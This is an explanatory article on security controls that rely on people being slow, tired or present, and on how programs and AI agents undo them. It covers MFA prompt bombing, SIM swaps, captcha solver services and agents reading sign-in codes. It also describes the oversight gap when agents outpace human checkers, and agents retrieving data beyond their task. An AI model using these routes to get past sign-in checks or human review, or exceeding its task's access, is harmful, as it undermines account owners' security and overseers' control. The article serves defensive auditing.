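# Security controls that depend on people being slow, tired or physically present

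## What these controls assume and how to find the assumption

In computer security, a control is any rule, check or mechanism meant to prevent, limit or reveal harmful use of a system. Examples include a password prompt, a ceiling on daily withdrawals, a manager's approval of a payment and a log of who opened which file. Many controls work partly because the people they constrain type slowly, get bored, go home in the evening and can be in only one place at a time. Designers have relied on these limits for so long that they seldom write them down. When a program takes the person's place, the control may run exactly as before but provide much less protection.

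People have used bots online for decades. A bot is any program that acts on a service in place of a person, whether or not it uses AI. Scripts that buy concert tickets or look up a price every minute are bots. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line (a window for typing text instructions to a computer) or another program's interface. An ordinary script follows fixed steps and usually stops when a page changes or a step fails. An agent can read the error message and try something else, and its owner does not need to know how to program.

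People mostly use a service through a screen with buttons and forms, while programs often send it instructions directly through its API, an interface built for programs. To show that it may act on an account, a program typically sends a token, a string that lets whoever holds it act on the account within the permissions attached to it. A service that checks only the token cannot distinguish between the employee who created it, an agent the employee gave it to, and a thief.

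Permissions have a related weakness. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) points out that an agent with legitimate access to sensitive data may still retrieve information that its task did not need, or pass it to a tool that should not have it. Employees could always do the same, but broad permissions were tolerable largely because no employee had the time, or much reason, to read everything the permissions covered.

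### Pace, effort and presence

The pace assumption is the unstated belief that nobody will act faster or more often than a person can. A café that offers free refills relies on it when it sets no limit, because no customer can drink forty coffees before lunch.

The effort assumption is the unstated belief that people will tire, lose interest or stop when a task is tedious or blocked. If a shop requires a posted form, the original receipt and two phone calls for a ten-euro refund, it will pay out far less than it owes.

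The presence assumption is the unstated belief that a particular person is physically present when an action takes place. A courier who collects a signature at the door relies on this assumption, because the signature is usually a scrawl that doesn't identify the signer.

Assumptions about an attacker's pace and effort call for different repairs, even though a fast program is usually also a tireless one. A cap on requests per hour slows a program down but doesn't stop it from continuing to try. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, has recently described both problems. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, its head, Richard Horne, attributed the danger to "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", which attackers can now find and exploit at scale.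 When an organisation tolerates a flaw for years, it is very often relying on the effort assumption, expecting that nobody will bother to exploit the flaw.

When Horne gave that warning, on 3 November 2026, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, but three weeks later the agency had. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported the agency's finding that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September and had become faster, larger in scale, more persistent and less costly. None of the weaknesses involved were new, however, and the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Because the finding is an agency's account of incidents rather than a measurement, it cannot show how much of the rise came from speed and how much from persistence. It fits the forecast in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI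 would change how fast and how widely attackers operate but leave their goals much the same.

### The actor and the checker

A person can be either the actor or the checker in a control. The actor is the person the control slows down, such as a clerk, a customer or an intruder guessing passwords. The checker is the person who must keep up, such as a manager who approves payments, an analyst who reads alerts, or an account owner who gets a phone prompt to confirm that a sign-in is genuine.

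Automating the actor removes any protection that the slowness and dullness of a task may have given. A form that took a person twenty minutes takes a program a fraction of a second. The checker works no faster than before, but the requests arrive faster. If *r* requests arrive an hour and each takes *t* hours to judge properly, one checker can keep up only while *r* × *t* is at most 1. In an invented example, a manager needs two minutes to judge each payment, so can judge 30 an hour, and the staff submit 20 an hour. If software doubles the staff's output, 40 requests arrive every hour and the manager falls behind by 10. By the end of an eight-hour day, 80 payments are waiting, unless the manager has started to skim.

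How much automation a control can tolerate depends on whether it relies on the actor being slow or on a person checking what the actor does. A control that relies on the actor's slowness may have enough margin that a program ten times faster than a person does no harm, but a checker who is already busy has almost no margin.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in critical infrastructure, calls the checker's problem the "speed-oversight gap". Systems that act at machine speed can outpace human monitoring, validation and approval, leaving periods in which actions go unobserved or become irreversible. The survey treats this as qualitatively new, although fast scripts could always overwhelm a reviewer. The difference is that an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can read the whole sequence beforehand and approve it once. The survey also lists automation bias, the tendency of operators to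 rely too much on what a system tells them, which can undermine a checker's review even when there is plenty of time.

The people doing the checking also get tired, and an attacker can exploit that. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's sign-in rules, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, describe attackers who send an account owner repeated approval requests until the owner accepts one to make them stop. The attack works because the owner gives up before the attacker does, which is the reverse of what the control's designers assumed.

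### From work factor to deliberate slowness

The idea that a control can protect information by making an attack laborious is an old one. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, took the principle of the work factor from physical security. It compares the work needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. A person typing one guess every ten seconds (a pace chosen here for illustration) would need about 159 eight-hour days to try them all. A program trying a million a second, the speed Saltzer and Schroeder imagined for a well-equipped attacker, would need less than half a second.

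They thought the principle applied only imperfectly to computers. Many mechanisms cannot be defeated by systematic trial, so an attacker has to look for a mistake in how the programmers built them, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. That reservation still holds for finding bugs, although one can calculate how long it takes to open a million records.

Their glossary also defines a useful but less widely used term, "prescript", which is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, meant to create an opportunity for human judgment about whether the access is needed. A box that asks for a reason before a file opens is a modern prescript. Having to type a reason may make an employee reconsider, but a program can enter a plausible one every time without anyone judging whether the access is needed.

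Three decades later, the legal scholar Surden (2007) applied the same reasoning to ordinary snooping. *Structural Rights in Privacy* argued that much of what people take to be legal privacy really rests on the effort and expense of intruding. Some physical and technical barriers are explicit, like a landowner's fence. Others are latent, meaning that they are obstacles that follow from the state of technology and that nobody designed as protection. One of Surden's examples is the paper court file, which was public and could contain social security numbers and financial details. To find a particular fact, a person had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for one file after another and search through thousands of pages, so society needed no law against doing this in bulk. Courts then put searchable documents on public websites, which removed the protection without any change in the law.

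Surden draws several conclusions about latent barriers, and most apply to security controls with little adjustment. The barriers go unnoticed because few people ask what is preventing unwanted conduct as long as something is. They also tend to fail abruptly, and conduct that was nearly impossible becomes almost effortless. Their replacement may be weaker, because a practical difficulty prevents conduct in advance, whereas a law only provides for a penalty afterwards. By the same reasoning, a memo that forbids bulk downloads is a poor substitute for a system that would take three years to complete them.

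If no rule stops an agent from reading everything its owner can access, that may not mean anyone decided to allow it. Surden suggests that the question may never have come up, perhaps because the effort of reading everything made a rule unnecessary. That seems right, though it does not settle what the rule should now be. The effort required held back useful conduct along with harmful conduct, so Surden advises restoring limits only on conduct known to be harmful. For example, a hospital that wants an agent to look for drug interactions across all its patients should not have to bring back the limits that paper files imposed.

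*Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) takes up the question of repair, explicitly citing Surden, and collects systems that their designers made slow on purpose. IEX, an American stock exchange, sends all trading messages through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds and reduces the advantage of the fastest traders. The iPhone, in the version they describe, allowed four wrong passcodes without delay and then imposed waits of 1, 5, 15, 15 and 60 minutes, a total of 96 minutes by the ninth mistake. Ohm and Frankle define a desirably inefficient system as one that solves a basic problem (unlocking a phone) less efficiently than it could in order to solve a related problem that involves human values or judgment (letting in a forgetful owner and keeping out a thief).

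An advantage of deliberate delays is that the designer can change a number if they turn out too short or too long. Ohm and Frankle suggest shaping such delays to match the natural barrier that technology has removed. Such delays are vulnerable to loopholes, so they stress that the designer must make sure everybody undergoes the delay. They admire the coil of cable because any message that reaches the exchange must have passed through it. A delay written in software would have been cheaper, but much easier to bypass unseen.

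The phone and the courthouse suggest a test for controls that depend on slowness, though neither work states it in quite this form. The test is whether the control itself enforces the delay or the delay comes from the limits of the person facing it. The phone's delay still works against automation because the phone enforces it, while the courthouse's delay depended on how fast a reader could walk and read, so automation removed it. Captchas, the puzzles that websites set to keep bots out, are also on Ohm and Frankle's list. They do worse on this test than the other examples because the mental effort they require depends entirely on who or what is solving the puzzle.

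### An audit in five steps

Each control has to be checked individually, because some do not depend on human limits. Cryptographers, for example, chose the length of modern encryption keys to withstand guessing by programs that never tire. TechRadar's *Your security team doesn’t know about half its users*, by the chief executive of the security vendor Menlo Security, claims that agents break every assumption behind sign-in systems, behaviour monitoring and data-loss tools. That claim is too broad, and the article does not test any controls.

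Surden ends by asking lawmakers what effort or expense a new technology reduces, what unwanted conduct that effort or expense held back, and what else could hold it back without restricting useful conduct. The procedure below adapts these three questions to a single control and adds steps for measuring pace and searching for other routes.

1. Write down what the control protects, as narrowly as possible. One mechanism often protects several things, and they may need separate entries.
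2. Name the assumption it needs (pace, effort, presence or none), and note whether it concerns the actor or the checker.
3. Estimate how fast a person and a program can each perform the action. The pace ratio is the number of actions a program can take in a given time divided by the number a person can take.
4. List every route to the same action: the screen, the API, the command line, and any import or export tool. Judge the control by its weakest route. One service delayed a deletion for people at the screen and carried it out immediately through the API.
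5. Give a verdict: holds, holds with a changed setting, or fails.

The second step is the hardest because specifications rarely state the assumption. It helps to look for verbs that imply a human actor ("notices", "confirms", "reviews", "visits") and reread the sentence with a program as the subject. For example, a rule that gives unlimited access to anyone who "visits the reading room" has a very different effect when a program can make fifty visits a second.

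NIST's sign-in rules are an example of a specification whose writers state their assumptions. The rules define resistance to phishing (tricking people into signing in to an impostor's site) as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person signing in. They require some sign-in methods to demonstrate intent through an explicit response, such as pushing a button, so that malware cannot use the method without the owner's knowledge. They also warn that a face in front of a phone's camera does not necessarily show intent, since the camera may catch it while the owner is doing something else. But the rules still partly assume that a person is present, because in the camera case NIST accepts a tap on either a physical or a software button, and an agent that operates the screen may be able to press the software one.

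A control gets the verdict *holds* if a program gains no more from it than a person would, by any route. NIST's limit on wrong guesses is an example. Unless a particular sign-in method has its own rule, a service must disable the method after at most 100 consecutive failures. NIST says this number balances the chance of a lucky guess against the nuisance of locking out the owner. Against a random six-digit code, 100 guesses succeed about once in 10,000 times. Because the limit is on attempts rather than time, a faster guesser reaches it sooner but gets no extra guesses.

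A control *holds with a changed setting* if someone only has to change a number or extend the existing mechanism to another route. It *fails* if no setting would restore the protection without making the system useless for its ordinary work, so the organisation needs a different mechanism.

The pace ratio measures how much of a control's old protection came from slowness, but the auditor's verdict depends on whether the control had any other protection. A ceiling on wrong guesses still works at an enormous ratio, while the manager in the payments example was overwhelmed at a ratio of two.

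### A worked example: one million records

Suppose a public agency keeps a million personal records (all figures here are invented). Any clerk with an account may open any record for a work purpose. The system logs each opening, and a supervisor reviews one in every hundred, spending 30 seconds on each.

A clerk who opens a record every 20 seconds can open 1,440 in an eight-hour day. Opening all one million records would take the clerk about 694 working days, or roughly three years. A program that uses the clerk's account and reads 50 records a second would take 20,000 seconds, which is under six hours. The pace ratio is 50 × 20 = 1,000. Over a full calendar day it rises to 3,000, because the program can run for 24 hours and the clerk works for eight.

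The access rule is the same in both cases, and it permits each individual opening of a record. But the agency had two protections and had written down only the rule, which limited who could open a record. The other was the clerk's slowness, which limited how many records one account could expose. The automated copying of files from the US National Security Agency exploited this kind of gap.

The program also gives the supervisor too much to check. For a single clerk, checking one opening in a hundred means about 14 a day, or seven minutes' work. At the same rate, the program's run produces 10,000 openings to check. That would take the supervisor more than 83 hours, but the run is over before the first afternoon ends. Keeping pace would take fifteen supervisors working without a break.

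| What the control protects | Assumption | Clerk | Program | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any record, from someone without an account | None | No access | No access | Holds |
| The whole collection, from someone with an account | Pace and effort (actor) | 694 working days | Under 6 hours | Holds with a changed setting, if the system can cap openings per account |
| Discovery of improper openings by a supervisor | Pace (checker) | 7 minutes of checking a day | 83 hours of checking for one run | Fails at this speed |

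Suppose the system has a daily cap on record openings per account, but nobody ever switched it on. A cap of 2,000 leaves room for the fastest clerk, and a program using one account would need 500 days to open the million records. The supervisor would have only 20 of the program's openings to check each day, which takes ten minutes, so the third verdict changes even though the review itself stays the same. It therefore makes sense to repair the controls on the actor first and then audit the checker again.

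The cap could still fail in two ways. If it applies only to the screen, and a reporting tool can fetch the same records through the API or an administrator can from the command line, a program with access to either route could again finish in under six hours. The cap also applies to each account separately, so a hundred agents with their own accounts could finish in five days without any of them exceeding it. The audit should therefore also record who can create accounts and tokens, and how many.

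## Sign-in prompts, one-time codes and security keys

A limit on what an account may do is useful only if other people cannot get into the account. Passwords alone do not prevent that, because thieves collect them in bulk and sell them. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires two kinds of proof at sign-in, usually something the person knows, such as a password, and something the person has, such as a phone. A fingerprint or face is a third kind, but NIST accepts it only together with a physical device.

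Almost any second factor is far better than none. According to The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks*, more than 97% of identity attacks are password attacks, and Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. These figures probably reflect bulk attempts with stolen passwords, which fail when a service requires anything more than a password. They are a poor guide to how well MFA stops an attacker who keeps working on one account, and they don't cover an agent that has the owner's password and permission to use it.

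### What each factor proves

To check a sign-in by text message, the service sends a random number to the phone number on file, and someone must type it into the sign-in page. NIST requires at least six digits, and a code works only once and for at most ten minutes. A correct code proves that whoever is signing in can read messages sent to that number, but not that they have the owner's phone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, describes in its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) how criminals used phone companies' own tools to move victims' numbers to SIM cards they controlled, and so received the codes. NIST now classes codes sent over the telephone network as "restricted", so an organisation that uses them must offer an alternative and have a plan for phasing them out.

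An authenticator app needs no message. At set-up, the app and the service store the same secret key, *K*. To produce a code, the app combines *K* with the current time *T* and shortens the result, usually to six digits:

code = shorten(*f*(*K*, *T*))

Here *f* is a standard cryptographic function. The service does the same calculation and compares the two results. A match proves that someone could see the app or had a copy of *K*.

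With a push prompt, the owner of an account doesn't have to type a code. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, describes how the service sends a signal to an app on the owner's phone, and the owner opens the notification and accepts. This proves that someone tapped a button on the phone, but nothing connects the tap to a particular sign-in page, so the owner may be approving a stranger's sign-in from another continent.

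Number matching adds the missing connection between the sign-in page and the app. The page displays a number, and the owner has to type it into the app. Approval then proves that someone with the phone also knew the number.

A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or connects to it wirelessly. When the owner registers it with a service, it creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, gives the service the public key and keeps the private one. At each sign-in, the service sends a new random challenge, the owner touches the device, and the device signs the challenge with the private key. The service checks the signature with the public key. Passkeys work the same way but are usually stored on a phone or laptop, and many sync between the owner's devices. A valid signature proves that the private key was used for this sign-in. The touch is evidence that somebody was physically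 at the device, which is called user presence.

| Factor | Safe only if the person is attentive? | Needs a body? | What a program needs to supply it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | Yes | No | Access to the messages |
| Code from an app | Yes | No | The secret key, or a view of the app |
| Push prompt | Yes, entirely | No | Control of the phone's screen |
| Push prompt with number matching | Yes, but less so | No | Control of the phone's screen and a view of the sign-in page |
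| Passkey confirmed on screen | No | No | Control of the unlocked device, and its PIN if the device asks for one |
| Security key with a touch | No | Yes | No reading or clicking is enough |

### Intent and phishing resistance

NIST's sign-in rules (SP 800-63B-4 in the 2025 edition) treat two of these properties separately. One is authentication intent, the user's explicit response that keeps malware from signing in unnoticed. The authenticator (the device or app that supplies the proof) must establish this intent itself, so a checkbox on the website is not enough.

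Typing in a one-time code counts as an explicit response, just as pushing a button on a security key does. Treating them alike is reasonable for the threat NIST describes, since malware on a laptop normally cannot read the display of a separate token. It is no longer reasonable when a program can both read the code and enter it, because the program can then make the explicit response itself, whereas a physical button involves no code for it to read.

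The other property is phishing resistance, which must not rely on the user's vigilance. This rules out every factor in which someone copies a value by hand, including codes sent by text, codes from an app and number matching. NIST's reason is that a copied value isn't tied to a particular session. An impostor's site can collect the value and pass it on to the real site. A careful person may notice the wrong address, and training may increase the number who do, but the protection still depends on how alert the person is at the time, and an attacker using a program can keep trying until someone misses it.

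Cryptographic factors check the site by calculation, and NIST accepts two methods. In verifier name binding, the authenticator chooses its secret based on the site's authenticated domain name. WebAuthn, the web standard that security keys and passkeys use, works this way. If a lookalike address fools the owner into touching the key, the key still won't use the secret for the real site. In channel binding, the signature also covers an identifier for the encrypted connection, so an impostor cannot reuse the signature on another connection. US government smart cards use channel binding, which NIST considers more secure because it works even if the impostor has obtained a certificate in the real site's name.

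Asking whether an authentication factor depends on human vigilance is a useful way to separate strong factors from weak ones. A factor that relies on a person noticing something assumes that the person will keep making the effort to check, so repeated attempts will weaken it. Repeating an attempt doesn't make it more likely to succeed when the check is a calculation.

A phishing-resistant factor may still be useless as proof that someone is present. Software that holds a private key and signs without any user action resists phishing, but nobody needs to be in the room. A pocket code generator normally requires someone to read its screen, but an impostor can trick that person into revealing the code. NIST's highest assurance level requires phishing resistance and a private key that cannot leave its hardware. A security key used on its own as the physical factor at that level must also demonstrate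 the user's intent to authenticate.

### Tired approvers

In prompt bombing, also called an MFA fatigue attack, an attacker with a stolen password sends the account's owner repeated approval requests to wear them down. The best-known case is the September 2022 breach of the ride-hailing company Uber. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password and repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker then reached other employees' accounts and internal tools, and downloaded some internal messages and invoice information, but Uber found no sign of access to customers' data.

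Dark Reading's *Uber* reports that, after the early requests failed, the attacker messaged the contractor on WhatsApp, posing as technical support, and told them to accept. The company's statement leaves this out. If that is right, the contractor was tired of the requests and wanted them to stop, but also had what looked like an official reason to accept.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found the same mixture in other attacks in 2021 and 2022 by Lapsus$, the loose group that Uber blamed, and by similar groups. Some prompts came late at night. In a few cases the attackers posed as help-desk staff in a chat and encouraged employees to approve the prompts. They also paid insiders to approve requests. A second factor does little to prevent that, because the person approving is present, awake and willing.

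The Board concluded that the MFA in common use was not sufficient for most organisations facing this kind of attack. It found that number matching had helped some of them and that hardware keys built to the FIDO2 standard had been the most resilient. The Board's evidence came from interviews and written answers involving nearly 40 organisations and individuals, and some of the victims declined to take part. The ranking is therefore an informed judgment rather than a measurement, although it is what one would expect from how the factors work.

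Microsoft's *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reported that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. An attacker with many stolen passwords therefore doesn't need to wear anyone down. If 100 employees each have an independent 1% chance of accepting the first prompt, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 employees it is about 95%. NIST recommends limiting how many push notifications a service sends after the last successful sign-in. This is a sensible defense against repeated prompts, but an attacker who sends each person a single prompt stays under any such limit.

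Weinert also reported that number matching, combined with showing the user the location of the sign-in and the app involved, eliminated fatigue attacks in live customer environments. The post gives no count of users or attacks, and Microsoft reports a single result for both changes, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. The explanation is still convincing. A user who did not start the sign-in doesn't know the number, so the attacker has to send it some other way, "which the user shouldn't accept". The control therefore still depends partly on the user's vigilance. The attacker who messaged the Uber contractor on WhatsApp, for example, could have included a two-digit number.

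NIST's current rules are stricter than Microsoft's 2022 design. They no longer allow prompts that ask people to compare two values and press approve, because people approve without comparing. Picking the right number from a short list is not enough either, since a person can guess. The user has to transfer a secret between the sign-in page and the phone, by hand or by scanning a code, and the secret needs at least six digits, compared with two in Microsoft's design.

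Microsoft has since made number matching compulsory for every push notification from its Authenticator app, as ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks* reported, so the 1% rate describes a prompt that this app no longer sends. The rate is still relevant to products with a plain approve button. Attackers still use prompt bombing. DomainTools, summarising Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches, reports that it played a part in 14% of social engineering incidents, in which the attacker manipulates people, but this figure does not measure how often people accept the prompts. Cisco Talos' *From the field to the report and back again*, which draws on the security company's own casework, still lists push fatigue among the ways attackers get past MFA.

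The bigger change is that attackers increasingly avoid the prompt. Cisco's *Inside the Talos 2025 Year in Review* reports that fraudulent device registration rose 178% in a year. In many cases the attacker phoned an administrator and persuaded them to register a device. A security key doesn't protect an account if an administrator will add a stranger's device to it. Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation targeting the keys to the kingdom* found that universities were the most targeted sector for device compromise. They have large numbers of unmanaged devices and can do little to verify new ones. They were poor targets for attacks that try many sign-ins, because most had enforced lockouts and limits on attempts. Telephone persuasion may also be getting more effective. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports a 40% increase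 in the success of social engineering on mobile devices.

### When an agent signs in for the user

In all these cases the person at the other end was a stranger, whereas an account's owner wants their own AI agent to get in. The service can no longer assume that a completed sign-in involved a person. George (2026), in *The MFA Identity Trap*, argues that MFA verifies control of an authenticator, not identity. Once an owner gives an agent access to the place where the codes arrive, the agent has that control.

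An agent that is allowed to read its owner's mailbox to sort invoices can also read any sign-in code that arrives there. A correct code shows only that whoever entered it had access to the mailbox, which the agent also has. NIST bars sending sign-in codes by email, for reasons that predate agents, but exempts the recovery codes that services send when an owner has lost access. An auditor should therefore check what a service's recovery page sends, even if the service has stopped emailing sign-in codes.

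Text messages raise the same problem if they also appear on the computer the agent uses. NIST allows one device to receive both the sign-in page and the message, provided the device doesn't leak information between the two channels "without the claimant's participation". An agent that reads the message and types the code into the page creates such a leak, so the second channel no longer adds any protection.

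The protection that app codes provide depends on where the secret key *K* is stored. Some people keep it in a password manager next to the password, and NIST lets owners store a copy in a syncing service so that they can move to a new phone. Any program that can read a copy could produce valid codes. If the agent can open a store that holds both the password and *K*, the account in practice has only one factor.

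Number matching works less well when an agent starts the sign-in, even if the agent cannot touch the phone. It suits a person who starts a sign-in and then picks up the phone. With an agent, the number appears in the agent's browser, which the user may not be watching. If the agent sends the number in a chat message, the user is typing in a number that came through a separate channel, which Weinert said users shouldn't accept. Someone who does that several times a day for a genuine agent will probably find it harder to refuse an impostor.

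When a security key needs a touch, an agent can open the page, enter the password and trigger the request, but it can't finish signing in until a person touches the key. The key also helps protect the agent against phishing. An agent that follows a planted link to a lookalike site might hand over a password or a code, but the impostor could not get a usable signature from the key.

When a sign-in check stops an agent, the natural response is to hand over to the user. An agent operating a browser on the user's own machine can pause at the sign-in page while the user reads the address, enters whatever the service requires, touches the security key and then lets the agent continue. The user needs to see the page itself, since the agent's description of it may be mistaken. A handover also keeps the password from the agent, provided the agent cannot watch while the user types.

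Handing a sign-in over to the user is more awkward when the browser runs on a distant server, because the user cannot plug a key into it. NIST requires wireless keys to be within 240 metres of the machine, the furthest it expects Bluetooth to reach. Long-running agents need another arrangement anyway, and Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each one its own identity instead of an employee's.

Passkeys on a phone or laptop are harder to classify. If the device confirms a sign-in with a fingerprint, a person has to be there. If it accepts a PIN, the owner can share the PIN with the agent. If it only needs a click on the screen, the agent may be able to do that itself. NIST requires that entering the PIN or fingerprint be a separate operation from unlocking the phone or computer, so an unlocked device should not be enough, though NIST allows exceptions for devices that an organisation manages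 closely. A service that needs a physical button can ask for an attestation, a signed statement of the authenticator's type, and accept only separate hardware.

### What a touch leaves open

A touch shows that somebody was at the key, but not who, since a colleague or a child can also press the button. Adding a PIN or a fingerprint narrows this down, and some authenticators report to the service whether they checked one. If the authenticator reports that it checked neither, NIST tells the service to treat the sign-in as single-factor.

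Touching a security key doesn't show that the user understood what would follow. They may have touched it only because it was blinking. The key's signature covers the site's challenge and is specific to that site, but it doesn't cover what an agent plans to do there. A touch that lets an agent check a bank balance therefore also lets it move the money.

After sign-in, the browser usually identifies itself for the rest of the session with a cookie, a small piece of stored data that acts as a temporary pass. NIST permits cookies for keeping a session going but not as proof of who is signing in. The Cyber Safety Review Board described a criminal market in stolen session cookies, which let buyers skip the sign-in. An agent that takes over a browser in which its owner has already signed in also skips it, but with the owner's permission.

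In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper touches a security key to open a half-hour session on a payments site. Entering each payment by hand takes two minutes, so the bookkeeper can make 15 before the session ends. A software agent that takes three seconds per payment could make 600. The key works as designed in both cases, but one touch allows 40 times as many payments when the agent enters them.

The site could require another touch before any payment above a set limit, and show the payee and amount on a screen that the agent doesn't control. This would tie the touch to a particular payment, unlike a touch at sign-in. However, if the site asks for 600 touches, the bookkeeper will also get tired and may approve payments without checking them.

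### A verdict for each factor

In its latest annual Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) still places phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys among the best safeguards, and counts agents among the identities that an organisation now has to control. Whether a factor works depends on whether its job is to keep out strangers or to show that a person took part, and the audit lists these jobs separately. The verdicts below assume that nobody can add a new device or recover the account by an easier route. They don't cover code guessing, which depends on how many attempts are allowed.

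| Factor | Keeping out a stranger who has the password | Showing that a person took part when an agent signs in |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | Fails against a fake site or a hijacked phone number | Holds with a changed setting: messages go only to a phone the agent cannot read |
| Code from an app | Fails against a fake site | Holds with a changed setting: the secret key exists only on a device the agent cannot reach |
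| Push prompt | Fails: about 1% of users accepted the first one | Holds with a changed setting: the agent cannot operate the phone. Even then it shows a tap and little thought |
| Push prompt with number matching | Holds against repeated prompts, fails against a fake site or a persuasive caller | Holds with a changed setting: the agent cannot operate the phone, and the user reads the number from the sign-in page itself |
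| Passkey confirmed on screen | Holds | Holds with a changed setting: the service insists on a fingerprint or a physical button |
| Security key with a touch | Holds | Holds for the sign-in, but not for what the agent does afterwards |

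## Checks that a person is present

Websites also have to keep bots off pages that anyone may use, such as a sign-up form or a comment box. A stranger has no registered security key to touch, so the site has to look for other signs of a person. It may set a puzzle, check the visitor's browser or require the visitor to show their face. An employer who posts a laptop to a new hire's home relies on a similar sign of presence, often without thinking of it as a check.

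### From puzzles to silent scores

The best-known check is the captcha, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Von Ahn, Blum, Hopper and Langford set out the theory in 2003. A program generates and grades the test, most people can pass it, and existing programs cannot. The test's security rested on the limits of AI research, since a program that passed reliably would have solved an open problem in the field.

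*ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how generative models broke CAPTCHAs made of distorted text, and deep learning then broke those made of pictures. Designers could make the puzzles harder, but only to the point where people could still solve them.

By 2023, bots were better than people at solving CAPTCHAs. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles et al., 2023) reports accuracy of 85% to 100% for bots, mostly above 96%, and 50% to 85% for people. For distorted text, the human figure measures how much people agreed on the answer. Bots were also clearly faster on every type except the picture puzzles of Google's reCAPTCHA, which took people 18 seconds and bots 17.5. In a more natural setting, people took 22 seconds on the same puzzles.

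If bots pass a test more often than people do, the test increases the share of bots among the visitors it admits. Suppose that half of a site's visitors are bots (an invented share), and that bots pass 96% of the time and people 70%. Bots then make up 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.70), or about 58%, of those who get through, compared with 50% if there were no test. This assumes that every bot can solve the puzzle, which the crudest ones can't.

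Many websites have since stopped using puzzles. The current version of reCAPTCHA, v3, requires no action from the visitor. It gives each visit a score between 0.0 and 1.0, based on the browser and the visitor's behaviour, and the site's operators decide how to handle low scores. The default cut-off is 0.5. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues attribute the change in *Broken Gates* (2026) largely to puzzles driving customers away. They searched 350,174 landing pages for four major bot-checking services and found at least one on 35,786, about a tenth. Two-thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3. The true share of sites with a check must be higher, because sites usually put the check on an inner page such as the sign-up form.

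A puzzle tests whether the visitor can do something, while a score estimates whether the visit looks unusual. Xu and colleagues point out that both people and computers can now do what these checks require, so only anomalies are left to detect. But a browser, an account and a pattern of clicks can all look normal when no person is present.

In Ousat and colleagues' tests, commercial solver services passed every puzzle-type check but averaged only 23% on the score-based reCAPTCHA v3. Scoring is the better defence against those services. The 23% applies to solver services, not AI agents in general, and comes from test sites that the researchers built.

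Some researchers are still looking for a puzzle that only people can solve. In *Perceptual Gaps*, Chong (2026) tried strings of letters and digits drawn with keyboard characters, and none of the models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, solved any of them. Newer models have since replaced both. Chong doesn't claim the result will last, and notes that models can learn any task for which someone can label examples in bulk.

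### A price instead of a barrier

Even if no program could solve a puzzle, a bot's operator could pay a person to solve it. Solver services sell answers in bulk, using human workers, programs or both. Ousat and colleagues list seven such services, with prices from 10 cents to $5 per thousand puzzles. When a paid worker solves the puzzle, the captcha has worked as designed, since a human solved it, but it hasn't shown that the site's visitor is human.

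If an attacker can pay someone else to pass a check, the check only adds a cost to the attack. A solver who charges *c* per attempt, including failures, and succeeds with probability *p* costs the attacker an average of *c*/*p* per success. The check stops abuse worth less than that and has little effect on anything more valuable.

At a price of $2 per thousand attempts, each attempt costs 0.2 cents. Suppose a spam comment earns its sender 0.05 cents and a fake account sells for 5 cents (both invented values). If the solver always succeeds, the cost makes the comments unprofitable but is only 4% of the price of an account. At a success rate of 23%, the cost rises to about 0.9 cents per account, and selling fake accounts is still profitable.

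This is why cost matters more than whether a program can solve the puzzle. Better AI lowers *c*, but *c* was already low when people did the work. Ousat and colleagues cite an estimate that customers spend between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year to have puzzles solved. The estimate suggests that the checks cost somebody money, but its range is too wide to be much use for judging the size of the market.

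A captcha adds a small expense to each new account, which hardly affects an agent that opens one account for its owner. The agent may be able to solve the puzzle itself, and buying a solution would cost a fraction of a cent. The captcha therefore gets the verdict *fails* as evidence that a person is present, even where the added expense still makes it worth keeping.

Some websites now have the opposite problem, because they want to admit agents and keep people out. Xu and colleagues propose a test for them that turns the pace assumption into the check itself. The visitor has to understand written instructions, act on them and remember earlier steps, all within a time limit *τ* chosen so that

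*T*(AI) ≪ *τ* ≪ *T*(human)

where *T* is the time each needs and ≪ means "is much less than". A person could do all of it, but not fast enough. The design improves on earlier tests of this kind, which a ten-line script could pass without any reasoning. It does seem open to the same kind of hiring, though, since a person could have an agent take the test and then use the site in its place.

### Faces and voices

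A face check compares a camera image with a stored one. The comparison alone may not distinguish a face from a good picture of it, so the system also needs liveness detection, which looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera. NIST requires liveness detection for face recognition and recommends it for fingerprints and irises. It bans voice comparison, probably because programs now imitate voices well and a service has little besides the voice to examine on a telephone line.

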